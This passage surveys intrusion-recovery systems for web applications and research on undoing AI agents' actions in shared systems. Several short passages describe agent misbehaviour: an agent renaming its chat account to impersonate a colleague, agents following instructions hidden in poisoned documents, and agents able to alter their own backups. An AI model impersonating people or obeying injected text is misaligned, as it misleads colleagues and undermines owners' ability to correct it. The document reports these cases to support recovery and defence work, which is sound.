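The researchers also repeated the tests with some services unavailable. When Dpaste was offline, the login service and Askbot still repaired themselves, which closed the flaw at once, and Dpaste removed the code when it came back. When Dpaste never came back, Aire stopped trying after a while and alerted Askbot's administrator. When the credentials for a repair had expired, server B rejected it until the user who had created the script logged in and renewed the credentials.

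During normal use, Aire reduced the number of requests Askbot could handle by 19% for reading and 30% for writing. It stored 5.5 to 9.2 KB per request, or 8 to 12 GB a day on a fully loaded server. Chandra and colleagues say a year of this would fit on a 3 TB disk. That is about right for the reading test, but 12 GB a day adds up to about 4.4 TB a year.

The bigger obstacle is that every affected service has to run Aire. If the attack passes through a service without it, the repair stops there, and an administrator has to take over for that service and any further along the chain. The same happens if a service has already deleted the logs it needs, so one service that keeps its logs only briefly can limit the repair for every service after it. A service also has to stop normal work during its own repair, which Warp avoids. Applications built from many small services raise similar difficulties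 even within one company. In *µVerum*, Matos, Pardal and colleagues (2023) argue that recovery tools for single applications would not work there, because the parts are numerous, distributed and built with different technologies.

### Polygraph: removing a stolen device's changes

Devices that exchange only finished data, such as a phone and a laptop that synchronise their files, cannot recover by re-running requests. They may hold different versions until they next synchronise, and a bad change can replace the good version on all of them before anyone notices. *Effective and Efficient Compromise Recovery for Weakly Consistent Replication* (Mahajan, Kotla and colleagues, 2009) presents Polygraph, which recovers the data by tracing taint from the compromised device.

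*Weakly-consistent Distributed Collection Compromised Replica Recovery* (Rodeheffer, Wobber and colleagues, 2008), a patent application by four of the same researchers, explains how such a recovery could work. Each version of a file carries a list of the devices that contributed to it. At least one device acts as an archive, which keeps every version it receives and records when each arrived. When the owner reports a phone stolen, the other devices delete every version that lists the phone. The archive then restores the versions that the phone influenced only before the theft, and the good versions that bad ones had replaced.

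The table adapts the application's example to a phone stolen at time 4.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| New file that the thief creates at time 5 | Deleted |
| The laptop's edit of that file at time 6 | Deleted |
| The desktop's file, which the thief overwrites at time 6 | Restored from the archive |
| The laptop's edit at time 5 of a version the phone made at time 3 | Deleted, then restored |

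The second row shows a drawback of Polygraph's approach. If the laptop's owner added useful work to the thief's file, Polygraph discards that work along with the file. Chandra and colleagues criticise Polygraph for this and warn of significant data loss. Mahajan and colleagues say that it keeps as much uncompromised data as possible. Both statements can be true, because Polygraph treats an edit built on the thief's file as compromised.

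Controlling who can make changes or order deletions is simpler here than between companies. In Rodeheffer and colleagues' design, a single manager holds the key that authorises devices to make changes. After a phone is stolen, the manager cancels its authorisation and tells the other devices what to delete. The thief can sign false changes with the phone's key until then, but can't use it to order other devices to delete anything.

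## Shuttle, Rectify and Sanare: recovery without rewriting the application

Most of the systems described so far need changes to software that an organisation may not control. Phoenix is a modified database, Taser and Retro record inside the operating system, Warp works best with an extension in every user's browser, and Aire has to run on every service that an attack passes through. *Rectify* (Matos, Pardal and Correia, 2017) explains that a company may not have its application's source code, or may not find programmers who know the code well enough to alter it safely, and that the work takes time and money.

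A Lisbon group that includes Matos, Pardal and Correia has built several recovery systems for web applications in the cloud. Shuttle puts the recording into the cloud provider's platform, so customers don't have to add it. Rectify and Sanare treat the application as a black box. They log the requests that go in and the changes that come out, and use machine learning to match each change to the request that caused it.

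### Shuttle: replaying requests on rented machines

*Shuttle* (Nascimento and Correia, 2015) is meant for clouds in which the customer supplies an application and the provider runs the servers and database. A proxy in front of the application logs every web request with its start and end times. The provider's library, which connects the application to the database, logs which data items each request used, and the database keeps an ordered list of the operations on each item. Because the library is part of the provider's platform, the application's code can stay unchanged, except that it may have to get random numbers and the time of day from Shuttle, since replaying requests could otherwise give different results.

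Shuttle takes snapshots of the database without stopping the application. The administrator picks a moment in the near future. Requests that start before then use the old version of each data item, and later requests use a new version. A snapshot therefore contains either all of a request's changes or none of them.

After an attack, recovery takes four steps:

1. The administrator identifies the malicious requests or installs a corrected version of the application.
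2. Shuttle starts a second branch of the data from a snapshot that predates the intrusion. Users carry on with the first branch, damage included.
3. Extra machines rerun the legitimate requests on the second branch.
4. Shuttle briefly holds up new requests, reruns those that arrived during the recovery, and moves everyone to the second branch.

Rerunning the requests one at a time would be slow, but running them all at once could change the results. Shuttle starts them in their original order and lets two requests overlap only if they overlapped the first time. The list kept for each data item then forces overlapping requests to use that item in the same order as before. This fails if the repair leads two overlapping requests to an item that neither used originally. Suppose the item's value is 1, one request multiplies it by 5 and the other adds 1. The result is 6 or 10 depending on which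 goes first, and the log doesn't contain an order for these two operations. The application's programmers can supply a rule for merging such results.

Shuttle also groups requests into clusters that don't depend on each other and replays the clusters in parallel. Nascimento and Correia tested this on a question-and-answer site they wrote, using 100,000 old requests from the Stack Exchange sites. Each question formed a cluster with its answers, comments and votes, which gave 6,992 clusters. When they also counted the order of questions with the same tag as a dependency, only 56 clusters remained. A false dependency therefore slows Shuttle's replay but doesn't make it discard anyone's work.

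Shuttle can replay every legitimate request since the snapshot, or only the affected ones. For a selective replay, it traces forward from the malicious requests to everything that read their data. It may also have to trace backward to find and rerun the requests that produced some older values, because it doesn't store every old version. The table shows three attacks that used a stolen account, each discovered after ten days. The lower figure for selective replay applies if a snapshot already holds the lost data.

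| What the attacker did | Later requests affected | Selective replay | Full replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted the user's 4 questions | 0 | 0–605 requests | At least 38,620 |
| Deleted the user's 48 answers | 14 | 14–379 | At least 38,620 |
| Altered the user's 48 answers | 52 | 52–253 | At least 38,620 |

Full replay is still useful when the log is incomplete. In another scenario, an attacker stole the database password and changed 2,000 items directly, without sending a web request. Shuttle had no record of these changes, so it couldn't trace their effects. But loading the old snapshot removed them, and the replay didn't repeat them because they weren't in the log.

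Shuttle replays each request exactly as the browser sent it. If Alice's edit of a page included text that Eve had put there, the replay would save Eve's text again, a problem that Warp's browser extension addresses. Like Taser, Shuttle skips requests that originally failed. If a replayed request returns a different page, Shuttle can call a function written by the application's programmers, which may ignore the difference, notify the user or run another request.

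### Replay time and cost on Amazon's cloud

Nascimento and Correia replayed a million requests, 95% of which only viewed questions, on Amazon's cloud. The replay took 1,717 seconds one request at a time and 544 seconds with clusters. In a separate test, using three application servers instead of one cut the time from about 750 to 400 seconds. Recovery took 635 seconds while two test clients sent a constant 400 requests a second, and Shuttle held up new requests for the last 46 seconds.

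During normal use, Shuttle reduced throughput by about 12% when half the requests were writes and by 14% when 5% were. The extra machines for the 544-second replay cost less than a dollar. At the published prices, a much busier site with 20 million requests a day would pay about $48 a month to store three months of logs, if it didn't also store the pages it sent to users. Replaying ten days of that traffic at the measured speed would take about 30 hours and cost roughly $22. An organisation could easily afford that, but its users would work with damaged data for more than a day.

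### Rectify: learning what each request does

A provider has to build Shuttle into its platform, while Rectify needs only two proxies, one for the application's web requests and one for its database statements. Each proxy keeps its own log and nothing links the two, so if fifty people use the site in the same second, the logs don't show whose request caused which statement.

Rectify learns the links before the application goes into use. It sends one example of every kind of request, with the help of a program that explores the site, and pauses after each one. Any statement that appears during the pause must have come from that request. For example, Rectify might learn that a request to publish a post updates a time in the user table and inserts the title and text into the post table.

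When an administrator later marks a request as malicious, Rectify looks for its effects in two stages. First, a classifier identifies which learned example the request resembles. Rectify then inserts the request's title and text into that example's statements, and a second classifier searches the database log for the most similar statements.

SQL injection needs a different method, because an attacker can insert commands that no training example covers. Rectify identifies the statements that all the other requests at about that time would have caused, and attributes the rest to the malicious request. This worked in all six injection attacks that the researchers tried. But if the training missed a kind of legitimate request, Rectify would attribute that request's statements to the attack too.

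Rectify reverses the statements it has found as follows:

- It deletes a row that the attacker inserted, together with any rows that refer to it. An honest user's comment on the attacker's post would therefore disappear too.
- To reverse a change or deletion, it rebuilds the row from the log, applying every statement that affected the row except the malicious ones, and writes the result to the database.

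Matos and colleagues tested 42 standard classification algorithms on WordPress (a publishing system), LimeSurvey (for online polls) and MediaWiki. In the first stage, 32 algorithms identified every request correctly, and in the second, 20 found every statement. However, the test used only ten web addresses per application, and all three applications give each kind of page its own path. Accuracy in the first stage fell below 20% on a sample application that used one path for many pages, with the page's name as a parameter.

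Rectify reduced throughput by 14% to 18%, and its logs took up 5 to 8 GB per million requests. Undoing one request took 12 seconds on average, and undoing 1,000 took about 16 minutes.

### Sanare: files and outside services

Many applications also keep data in files or send requests to other companies' services, such as a payment processor. *Sanare* (Matos, Pardal and Correia, 2022) extends the approach to these files and requests, and handles irregular addresses. The researchers tested it on WordPress, the code-hosting system GitLab and the file-sharing system ownCloud. On GitLab and ownCloud, the simpler algorithms that had worked for Rectify matched no more than half of the examples correctly.

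Sanare therefore uses a neural network to estimate the probability that a given request caused a given operation, and accepts a match at 70% or more. One useful clue is the similarity between the values in the request and those in the operation, since text typed into a form often reaches the database unchanged.

For training, the administrator supplies at least one request for each function of the application. If a function behaves differently for different groups of users, each case needs its own request. Sanare runs the requests on an isolated copy of the application with dummy versions of the outside services, so no real payments go out. Sanare has to repeat the training whenever an update changes what the application does.

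To undo a request, Sanare restores database rows and files to their last version before the attack. If any of these operations fails, Sanare cancels the whole repair so that the database and files don't end up in different states. For outside services, someone has to configure the right response, such as a refund, in advance, and the service has to offer it.

Sanare reduced throughput by 12% to 17% on average and stored 17 to 29 GB of logs per million requests. Undoing one request took between 1.8 and 6 seconds, and undoing 60 took two to five minutes. For this test, the researchers picked ordinary requests at random and labelled them malicious, so the results show how fast Sanare works but not how well it would repair damage from a real attack.

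### What a small matching error does to a repair

A wrong match makes Sanare undo an innocent user's change, and a missed match leaves part of the attack in place. The table shows how often each error occurred in a test with a million pairs of requests and operations. Precision is the share of reported matches that were correct, and recall is the share of true matches that Sanare found.

| Type of operation | Precision | Recall |
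|---|---|---|
| Database statements | 97.7% | 98.0% |
| File operations | 97.3% | 98.4% |
| Requests to outside services | 97.9% | 97.5% |

These figures count pairs, and one request may cause several operations. Matos and colleagues nevertheless take the figures to mean that Sanare would find exactly the right operations for 97 requests out of 100. If a request caused five database statements and the errors were independent, Sanare would find all five only about 90% of the time.

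The precision may also be much lower in practice, because about half the pairs in the test were true matches, while in a real log most of the operations around the time of an attack belong to other people. Suppose a malicious request caused 5 database statements, and other requests caused 200 in the same few seconds. In the test, Sanare wrongly matched 2.2% of the unrelated pairs. At that rate, it would find 4.9 of the 5 malicious statements on average, along with 4.4 innocent ones, so nearly half of the statements it proposed to undo would be legitimate. The real error rate could differ, since unrelated operations in a real log may be easier or harder to tell apart than those in the test.

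Sanare can show the administrator its list of proposed reversals before it acts. Reviewing the list is practical for one request but much harder for a thousand. The administrator can also set the threshold below 70% to catch more of the attack, but the list will then be longer and contain more mistakes.

### Later work that used the attacker's data

Even perfect matching finds only what the malicious request itself did. This matters in the earlier bank example, where an attacker raises account A from 100 to 1000. The table shows two later actions, each considered separately: a customer deposits 5 into A, and a transaction (T3) adds a tenth of A to account B, which holds 50. Both cases assume that the action arrived as its own web request and that the matching made no mistakes.

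| System | A after the deposit (should be 105) | B after T3 (should be 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 105 | 60 |
| Rectify | 105 or 1005 | 150 |
| Sanare | 100 | 50 or 150 |

Shuttle gets both right because it reruns the requests on the correct balance. Rectify gets the deposit right if the logged statement is "add 5 to A". If the application calculated the new balance itself and sent "set A to 1005", Rectify repeats that statement and restores the false money. Rectify doesn't change B because it doesn't trace the attack's effects on other requests. Matos and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding dependency tracking like Shuttle's.

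Sanare returns A to its value before the attack and loses the deposit. Its designers accept this loss for any row or file that a legitimate user changed after the attacker did. Sanare also traces some later database work, but only to undo it, so B goes back to 50 if Sanare's rules connect T3 to the attack and otherwise stays at 150.

Those rules can also create false dependencies. One treats every later request in the same login session as dependent on the malicious one. In the wiki attack that Warp repaired, Eve's script sent its requests from Alice's session, so Sanare would count whatever Alice did in that session afterward as part of the attack. An optional rule does the same for all later requests under the same username, and Matos and colleagues warn that it can erase legitimate work if an attacker has impersonated the user.

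### R3: rerunning the past to test a correction

*R3* (Li, Kraft and colleagues, 2023) uses similar methods for debugging. It lets programmers rerun past requests on changed code, as Warp does with a security patch, but in a separate test copy of the database.

R3 records little beyond the input of each request and, for each transaction, which earlier transactions had committed when it began. It can omit the data itself because the application must keep all data that requests share in a database, change that data only through transactions, and always produce the same result for a request given the same input and data. The database must also provide snapshot isolation, under which a transaction sees the data as it stood when the transaction began.

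To replay a period, R3 restores the database to its state at the start of that period and runs the transactions in their original order. It delays committing each one until just before the first transaction that originally saw its changes. Two transactions that ran at the same time therefore still can't see each other's changes, which is necessary to reproduce some faults.

In one such fault, the education platform Moodle occasionally subscribed a user to the same forum twice. Each request checked for an existing subscription and added one if it found none, so two simultaneous requests could both add one. Moodle's developers took three months to find and correct the fault. Li and colleagues used R3 to test the developers' first correction, which combined the two steps into one transaction, and found that the fault could still occur. The developers' final correction made the database reject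 duplicates.

Recording slowed the complex transactions of the TPC-C benchmark by less than 0.1%, but the overhead reached 25% for very short queries, mainly because R3 sends the database an extra query for each transaction. R3 stored 42 to 100 bytes per request, compared with several kilobytes for Warp and Aire. At 1,000 requests a second, a 1 TB disk could hold more than three months of requests. Rerunning the corrected code took 11% to 78% of the original time, because R3 skipped requests that used unrelated tables. Li and colleagues ran these tests on parts of Moodle and WordPress that they had rewritten in Java.

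R3 can leave chosen requests out of a rerun, so in principle it could leave out an attacker's. It doesn't copy the corrected data back to the live database, though Li and colleagues describe that as a possible extension. The extension would have the same problem as Warp with the retailer's wrong price, since some customers might not have bought the item at the corrected price.

### Newer systems and use in practice

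*ANCORA* (2025) avoids learned matching by recording the system calls that each web request triggers. This also lets it trace files changed by programs that an attacker started through the web application. To recover, it restores a clean snapshot and reapplies the legitimate file and database operations. In tests with 10 applications and 20 attacks on known flaws, it reports 99.9% accuracy and a throughput loss of up to 17.8%. It recovered about 111 database operations a second, so a million would take about two and a half hours. If a legitimate request had calculated a value from the attacker's data, reapplying its operations would restore the wrong value.

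*Ultraverse* (Ko, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) takes the opposite approach to adoption. It supplies both a database system and a framework for building web applications, and an existing application would presumably have to move to that framework first. Together, the database system and framework can change a past query or request. Ko and colleagues report updates 10 to 693 times faster than with an ordinary database's flashback and redo.

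Some of the Lisbon group's other work needs less preparation. *Intrusion Recovery in Cloud Computing* (Matos, 2019) describes NoSQL Undo, which uses the log that a database already keeps for copying its data to other servers. An administrator can start using it after an attack, but can undo changes only as far back as that log goes.

None of the papers on Shuttle, Rectify, Sanare and R3 reports production use. Their tests ran prototypes on generated traffic or on requests replayed from old data. Oracle's more limited transaction backout is part of a commercial product.

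## Undoing an AI agent's actions in systems it shares with others

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools. The model writes a request, such as "set the price of part 12 to 50", ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result before writing its next request. The tools may reach files, databases and online services that people and other agents also use. If the agent makes a mistake there, or follows a harmful instruction hidden in something it read, its owner has to remove the agent's changes and their effects while keeping everyone else's work, much as after a break-in. The problem seems to be common. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of companies in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action.

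### How an agent resembles an intruder

An AI agent that makes a mistake usually has valid credentials, so access controls don't stop it, just as they don't stop an intruder with a stolen password. It can make many small changes that each look ordinary, and people may not discover the mistake until much later.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent had logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The chat system allowed every step. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would not have corrected the account's name in the chat system.

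Wang and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before it became visible was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. These figures are rough, because a language model did the annotation and rated its annotations high-confidence for only 38 of the 95 records. The delays also occurred within a single task, whereas an intruder may stay hidden for weeks, but they still give people and other agents time to use the wrong data.

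An agent's actions are easier to record than an intruder's because its requests pass through the software that runs its tools. That software can log every call with its inputs and result, whereas Retro had to log every program's requests to the operating system. If one of the tools runs shell commands, a log of calls isn't enough, because a single command can change any number of files. The recorder must then also log what each command changed, as Taser does.

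Establishing why the agent acted is much harder. At each step, the model works from its context, which contains its instructions, its earlier requests and everything its tools have returned. Once a wrong price is in the context, it could influence every later action, so a cautious recovery system would have to treat all those actions as dependent on the price. BEEP could split a web server's work into separate requests, but an agent's context has no such boundaries within a task.

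Replaying the agent without the wrong price is not a reliable test either. Models often give different answers to the same input, so the replay might differ for reasons unrelated to the price. Someone would first have to measure the normal variation, as Shafique and colleagues did for login sessions, and would have to pay for the model on every run.

### A wrong price and four ways to repair it

In this hypothetical example, a company keeps prices in a database, delivery rules on a wiki and invoices in a billing system. One log and one set of checkpoints cover all three.

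1. A pricing agent changes the price of a part from 5 to 50 by mistake.
2. Dana, an employee, edits the wiki page about delivery, which has nothing to do with prices.
3. A billing agent reads the price and calculates an invoice for 20 parts: 20 × 50 = 1,000. The correct total is 100.
4. The billing agent emails the invoice to the customer.

The table shows the result of each repair. Undoing in reverse order appears twice because the outcome depends on whose actions the company chooses to undo.

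| Repair | Price | Dana's edit | Invoice in the billing system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the checkpoint from before step 1 | 5 | Lost | Gone |
| Undo everyone's actions in reverse order | 5 | Lost | Gone |
| Undo only the pricing agent's actions | 5 | Kept | 1,000 |
| Remove everything tainted by step 1 | 5 | Kept | Gone |
| Selective re-execution | 5 | Kept | 100 |

None of the repairs can unsend the email. After a checkpoint restore, the customer still has an invoice for 1,000 that the company no longer has on file. Taint removal and selective re-execution at least identify the email as an effect of the wrong price, so the company knows whom to contact. The compensating action is to cancel the first invoice and send a correct one, with a refund if the customer has already paid.

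Taint removal works this well only if the recorded dependencies are accurate. Suppose the billing agent also updated the customer's address during the same task. The price was in its context at the time, so a cautious system would undo the address change too, which is a false positive. A system that searched only for copies of the wrong value, 50, might miss the invoice total of 1,000, which would be a false negative.

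Selective re-execution gives the best result in the table, but it requires rerunning the billing agent. The model might word the invoice differently or assign a new invoice number, which would cause the same kind of trouble as Alice's changed user ID in Retro. The company could reduce this risk by having an ordinary program calculate the total. The repair could then rerun that program with the price of 5 and put the new total into the existing invoice without rerunning the model.

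If a manager had noticed the high price and changed it from 50 to 6, restoring the old price of 5 would erase the manager's decision. Selective re-execution would repeat the manager's change and leave the price at 6.

### Finding where the mistake began

All these repairs assume that someone has traced the wrong invoice back to step 1. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) presents Origin, a tool for this kind of tracing that looks for the place in an application's code where harmful content first entered.

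The main example is GPT-Researcher, an application that writes research reports. A user receives a report with false information that came from a poisoned document in the application's knowledge base. The log shows which general functions the application used, such as planning or searching the web, but not which code ran. An analyst could use the log to identify the knowledge base as the likely source. However, the content might have entered through any of 1,518 calls in the code, and checking them by hand would have taken hours.

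Origin, by Cai and colleagues, divides the code into regions by the kind of information source each handles, such as web pages or stored documents. An analyst can then search only the relevant region and follow the data from there. In eight staged or reconstructed attacks on five applications, Origin found the right call in the code each time and reduced the code to inspect by 64% to 94%. If the application logged that call's inputs, the analyst can identify the exact document to remove. Otherwise, the analyst can only show the developers what to log next time.

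Origin covers applications whose own code determines the order of the steps, but not agents in which the model chooses each next step. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for those agents. A separate detector first supplies a suspected starting point. A small language model then goes backward through the agent's steps, judging whether each one served the task, and stops once it finds several consecutive steps that did. It lists the changes made in the steps that didn't serve the task and uses the affected services' documentation to decide which changes are reversible.

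If the agent only read things during the bad steps, the system resets the agent's conversation to an earlier point. If the agent changed anything, the system passes the case to a person, because resetting the conversation would leave the changes in place and the system does not yet reverse changes itself. In the price example, it would keep everyone's later work but leave the repair to the company's staff. The record that the small model reads may also contain the text that misled the agent, so El Hamraoui and colleagues list resistance to such text as a requirement for any recovery system.

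Undoing actions from too late a point in a run can leave the original error in place. People had previously marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs that Wang and colleagues examined. In 37 of these, the new annotation placed the start of the error earlier than they had.

### Going back to a checkpoint

Research on agents has paid little attention to recovery. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. The researchers found more work on collecting and retrieving that information than on controlling or recovering it, and they call rollback the rarest capability. They say their collection maps the field but is not a complete count.

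*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on agents, catalogues 452 safeguards, but its categories don't match the terms used for intrusion recovery. It classes measures such as logging, withdrawing access and notifying those affected as "recovery" controls, while cleaning an agent's memory or returning a software package to an earlier version is a "corrective" control.

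Many agent products do offer checkpoints, but what these contain varies widely. Wu and colleagues examined 12 systems and described five in detail:

| System | What a checkpoint restores |
|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results and pending steps |
| CrewAI | Progress on tasks, their outputs and the agents' memory |
| Hermes | Project files and the latest turn of the conversation |
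| Cline | Project files, the task history, or both |
| E2B | The files and running programs of an isolated computer |

None of these checkpoints restores a remote database or takes back an email. How much they can restore also varies. By default, Hermes keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project and leaves out files larger than 10 MB, while Cline sets no limit.

*AgentRewind*, by Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), lets the agent itself decide when to go back:

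1. At each decision by the model, the system saves the agent's context and records any changes to the files in its working directory.
2. If the agent concludes that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned.
3. The system restores both the files and the context to that checkpoint and adds the note to the context.
4. The agent continues from there.

One test shows why returning to an earlier point can work better than repairing damage with further changes. The agent had to fix a software library and catalogue a set of images, including six that were deliberately faulty and had to stay unchanged. In a run without AgentRewind, the agent used a wrong setting and overwrote the six files. It later made faulty replacements, but their contents did not match the originals. With AgentRewind, it made the same mistake but returned to the point just before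 the cataloguing step, kept its earlier repairs to the library and completed the task.

The main test used 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. With the model GPT-5.4, the agent completed 62.2% of the tasks without AgentRewind and 87.8% with it. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, another set of tasks, the improvement was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. When Zhuang and colleagues had AgentRewind restore the context but not the files, the agent completed 43.9% of the engineering tasks, far fewer than without AgentRewind. The agent apparently does worse when its changes remain in the files but its context no longer includes them.

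After each failed attempt in the main test, a checking program reported which requirement the agent had not met. The pricing agent would get no report that 50 is wrong. AgentRewind also would not restore the price, which is in a database outside the directory it restores.

AgentRewind was not built to preserve other people's later work. A restore reverts later changes to files in the directory and removes new files. If Dana's page were a file there, her edit would probably disappear. The tests did not expose this problem because each one involved a single agent's task.

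### Undoing each action with its opposite

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) extends undo to outside services by pairing each action with one that reverses it, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". RAC logs every tool call. If a call fails, RAC retries it or looks for another tool that could do the same job. If neither works, it uses the log to reverse all the agent's completed calls, latest first. It then adds a report of these steps to the agent's context.

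Developers can specify the pairs in the agent's settings or in each tool's description. If they haven't, RAC uses a language model to suggest them. RAC also has to find the inputs for each reversal, such as the booking's confirmation number, in the inputs and results of earlier calls. This can fail in the price example, because a request to set the price to 50 doesn't contain the old price. RAC can restore the price to 5 only if the tool returned the old price or the agent had looked it up beforehand.

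If RAC finds no reversing action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because many harmless tools have no reversing action, and stopping for each of them would interfere with normal use. But sending an email has no reversing action either, so RAC would skip the invoice email as if it had changed nothing.

The researchers added three problems to existing tests. These problems included failures that the agent's instructions did not mention. They compared RAC with an ordinary agent, the same agent with instructions on how to recover, and SagaLLM, which uses a language model to plan the task and its reversals in advance. The table shows how many of three attempts succeeded.

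| Problem | Ordinary agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines fail temporarily | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Machines fail permanently | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| The last of three flight bookings fails, so the agent must cancel the other two | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The third problem is the most similar to recovery, and RAC did not solve it reliably. When Perera and colleagues replaced the model with the more capable GPT-5.4, RAC failed all three attempts, though three are too few to say much about reliability. The comparison with SagaLLM is also uncertain, because they had to modify its published code to get it to work. In one longer test, the modified SagaLLM kept making new plans and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary reversals before it aborted.

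RAC reverses everything the agent did in a task, including any good work. It does not deliberately undo actions that other parties took independently, so Dana's edit would survive, but restoring the old price could overwrite the manager's price of 6. The invoice would stay at 1,000 if RAC reversed only the pricing agent's calls. RAC normally starts when something fails, but the wrong price change succeeds, so a developer would have to add a check that flags it as a mistake.

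### Holding changes back until the task is complete

It is easier to discard a change that nobody else has seen. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, therefore treat an agent's whole task as one transaction:

1. Cordon makes the agent's file changes in a private copy. The agent sees the changed files, but other users still see the originals.
2. It puts emails and other external effects in an outbox without sending them.
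3. As the agent works, Cordon records which results went into later files and messages.
4. At the end, it checks all the changes and waiting messages together against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the owner's rules. It may ask a person to approve some of them.
5. If everything passes, Cordon publishes the files and sends the messages. Otherwise, it discards them.

Checking a whole task can reveal problems that checking each step separately would miss. For example, an agent might read a log that contains a password, summarise the log and send the summary to a chat channel. Each step is reasonable, but together they may disclose the password. Cordon can stop the message because it has recorded that the summary came from the log.

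Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks that would lead an unprotected agent to break a rule. Cordon stopped all 45 violations, while adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14, detected 5 only afterward and missed 26. But the researchers built the tasks around five known kinds of risk, such as leaked secrets and mass deletions, so the perfect score is little evidence of how well Cordon handles other kinds of mistakes. Cordon would allow a price of 50 unless the owner had a relevant rule, such as one requiring approval for large price changes.

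In tests based on five failed tasks, discarding private changes took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could resume correctly in all 15 checks. Even with recording and checking, tasks took about a quarter less time with Cordon than without it, excluding the time spent waiting for approval.

Cordon preserves other parties' work almost automatically before a task's changes are published, because nobody can have built on changes they couldn't see. If Cordon stopped the pricing agent's task at that stage, the billing agent would have read a price of 5 all along. Cordon keeps records for an audit or a compensating action, but once a wrong price has passed the checks and been published, the billing agent can use it like any other price.

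Working in private also has drawbacks. Cordon copies the working directory before running a command, so large projects take longer to start. If other people edit the same files in the meantime, somebody has to combine the versions. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a standard merge detects changes to the same lines but not changes that contradict each other in meaning. Some systems, such as a company's live servers, cannot be copied, and an agent repairing them has to see the real effect of each step before choosing the next.

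### Letting agents correct work based on changed data

Lyu and colleagues designed CoAgent to prevent agents from interfering with each other when they work on the same live system at once. It is not meant to recover from an agent that does its own task wrongly, but it comes closest of these designs to selective re-execution.

CoAgent ranks agents when they start, and the final result should be the same as if they had worked one after another in that order. If a lower-ranked agent changes something that a higher-ranked agent has already read, CoAgent notifies the higher-ranked agent, whose model decides whether the change matters and corrects only the affected work. The model can therefore rule out false dependencies, which are common because agents often read far more than they use.

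Each tool that changes something has three parts. "Prepare" saves whatever a reversal would need, "execute" makes the change, and "reverse" restores the earlier state. For example, a tool that deletes a database first saves the database's structure and rows. A price tool built this way would save the old price of 5, which RAC might not have. If two agents' changes to the same item arrive in the wrong order, CoAgent can reverse the later-ranked change and apply the other one first.

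Emails and payments have no reverse part. CoAgent makes an agent wait to send them until every lower-ranked agent has finished.

Suppose the pricing agent ranks below the billing agent and notices its mistake before finishing. It sets the price back to 5, and CoAgent notifies the billing agent, which corrects the invoice. The customer never receives the wrong version because the email is still waiting to be sent. If the pricing agent finishes without noticing, the billing agent can email the wrong invoice. CoAgent also deletes an agent's saved undo data when the agent finishes, so the time available for recovery can be as short as a single task.

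In one case, an agent was repairing services that ran a faulty version of some software while a second agent made a trial copy of one of them. The second agent had read the faulty version before the repair, so its copy was faulty too. After CoAgent notified it, the second agent corrected the copy by changing one setting and kept the rest of its work. It made this correction 6.4 seconds after the repair. The two agents took 32.8 seconds running at the same time, compared with 50.2 seconds running one after the other.

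Across ten pairs of conflicting tasks, with ten attempts each, CoAgent was about 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one at a time and used 15% more tokens. Without coordination, 13% of attempts ended correctly. In five of the 100 attempts with CoAgent, an agent received a notification but misjudged whether it mattered. A 5% error rate may be acceptable when someone checks the result soon afterward, but in a long chain of dependent work, each agent could pass the mistake on.

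CoAgent keeps other agents' later work and prompts them to correct only what needs correcting. This works only if everyone makes changes through its tools. If Dana edits a page directly, CoAgent has no record of the edit. Correcting the price would leave her page intact, but if she had changed the price herself, a reversal could overwrite her change.

The table compares the four designs if the company discovers the wrong price a week after the agents have finished.

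| Design | What it could do after a week | Later work by others |
|---|---|---|
| AgentRewind | Restore the agent's directory, but not the price database | Probably lost if it is in the same directory |
| RAC | Restore the price, if the log still exists and contains the old value | Kept, except for later changes to the price |
| Cordon | Show what the agent published and sent | Kept, but the invoice stays wrong |
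| CoAgent | Nothing, because it has deleted the undo data | Kept, but the invoice stays wrong |

None of the four would correct the invoice. To do that, the company would need to keep the old values and a record of what each agent had read, both in a place the agents could not alter. The *Self-State Attacks* experiment showed that backups need this protection. If another company ran the billing system, it would also have to decide who may request changes to past work, as services do in Aire. An agent may also have saved the wrong price in its long-term memory, which would need a separate repair.

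### Actions that happen twice

Returning an agent to an earlier state can also cause new damage. Suppose an agent pays a supplier, and its owner then restores it to a checkpoint from before the payment. The supplier still has the money, but the agent has no record of the payment and may pay again when it resumes the task.

Resuming from some checkpoints normally makes an agent repeat its actions. In LangGraph, for example, an agent that resumes from an earlier checkpoint runs all the later steps again, including its tool calls. Wu and colleagues tested five systems on 347 recorded tasks and found that problems were common after a rollback. Some were repeated external effects, while others arose because the outside world had changed since the checkpoint or because the model made a different choice the second time.

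Payment services often prevent accidental repeats by attaching a unique key to each request and ignoring any later request with the same key. Wang and colleagues explain that this may not work for agents, because a restored agent writes a new request instead of resending the old one. The amount or description may differ slightly, so a key derived from the original request may not match.

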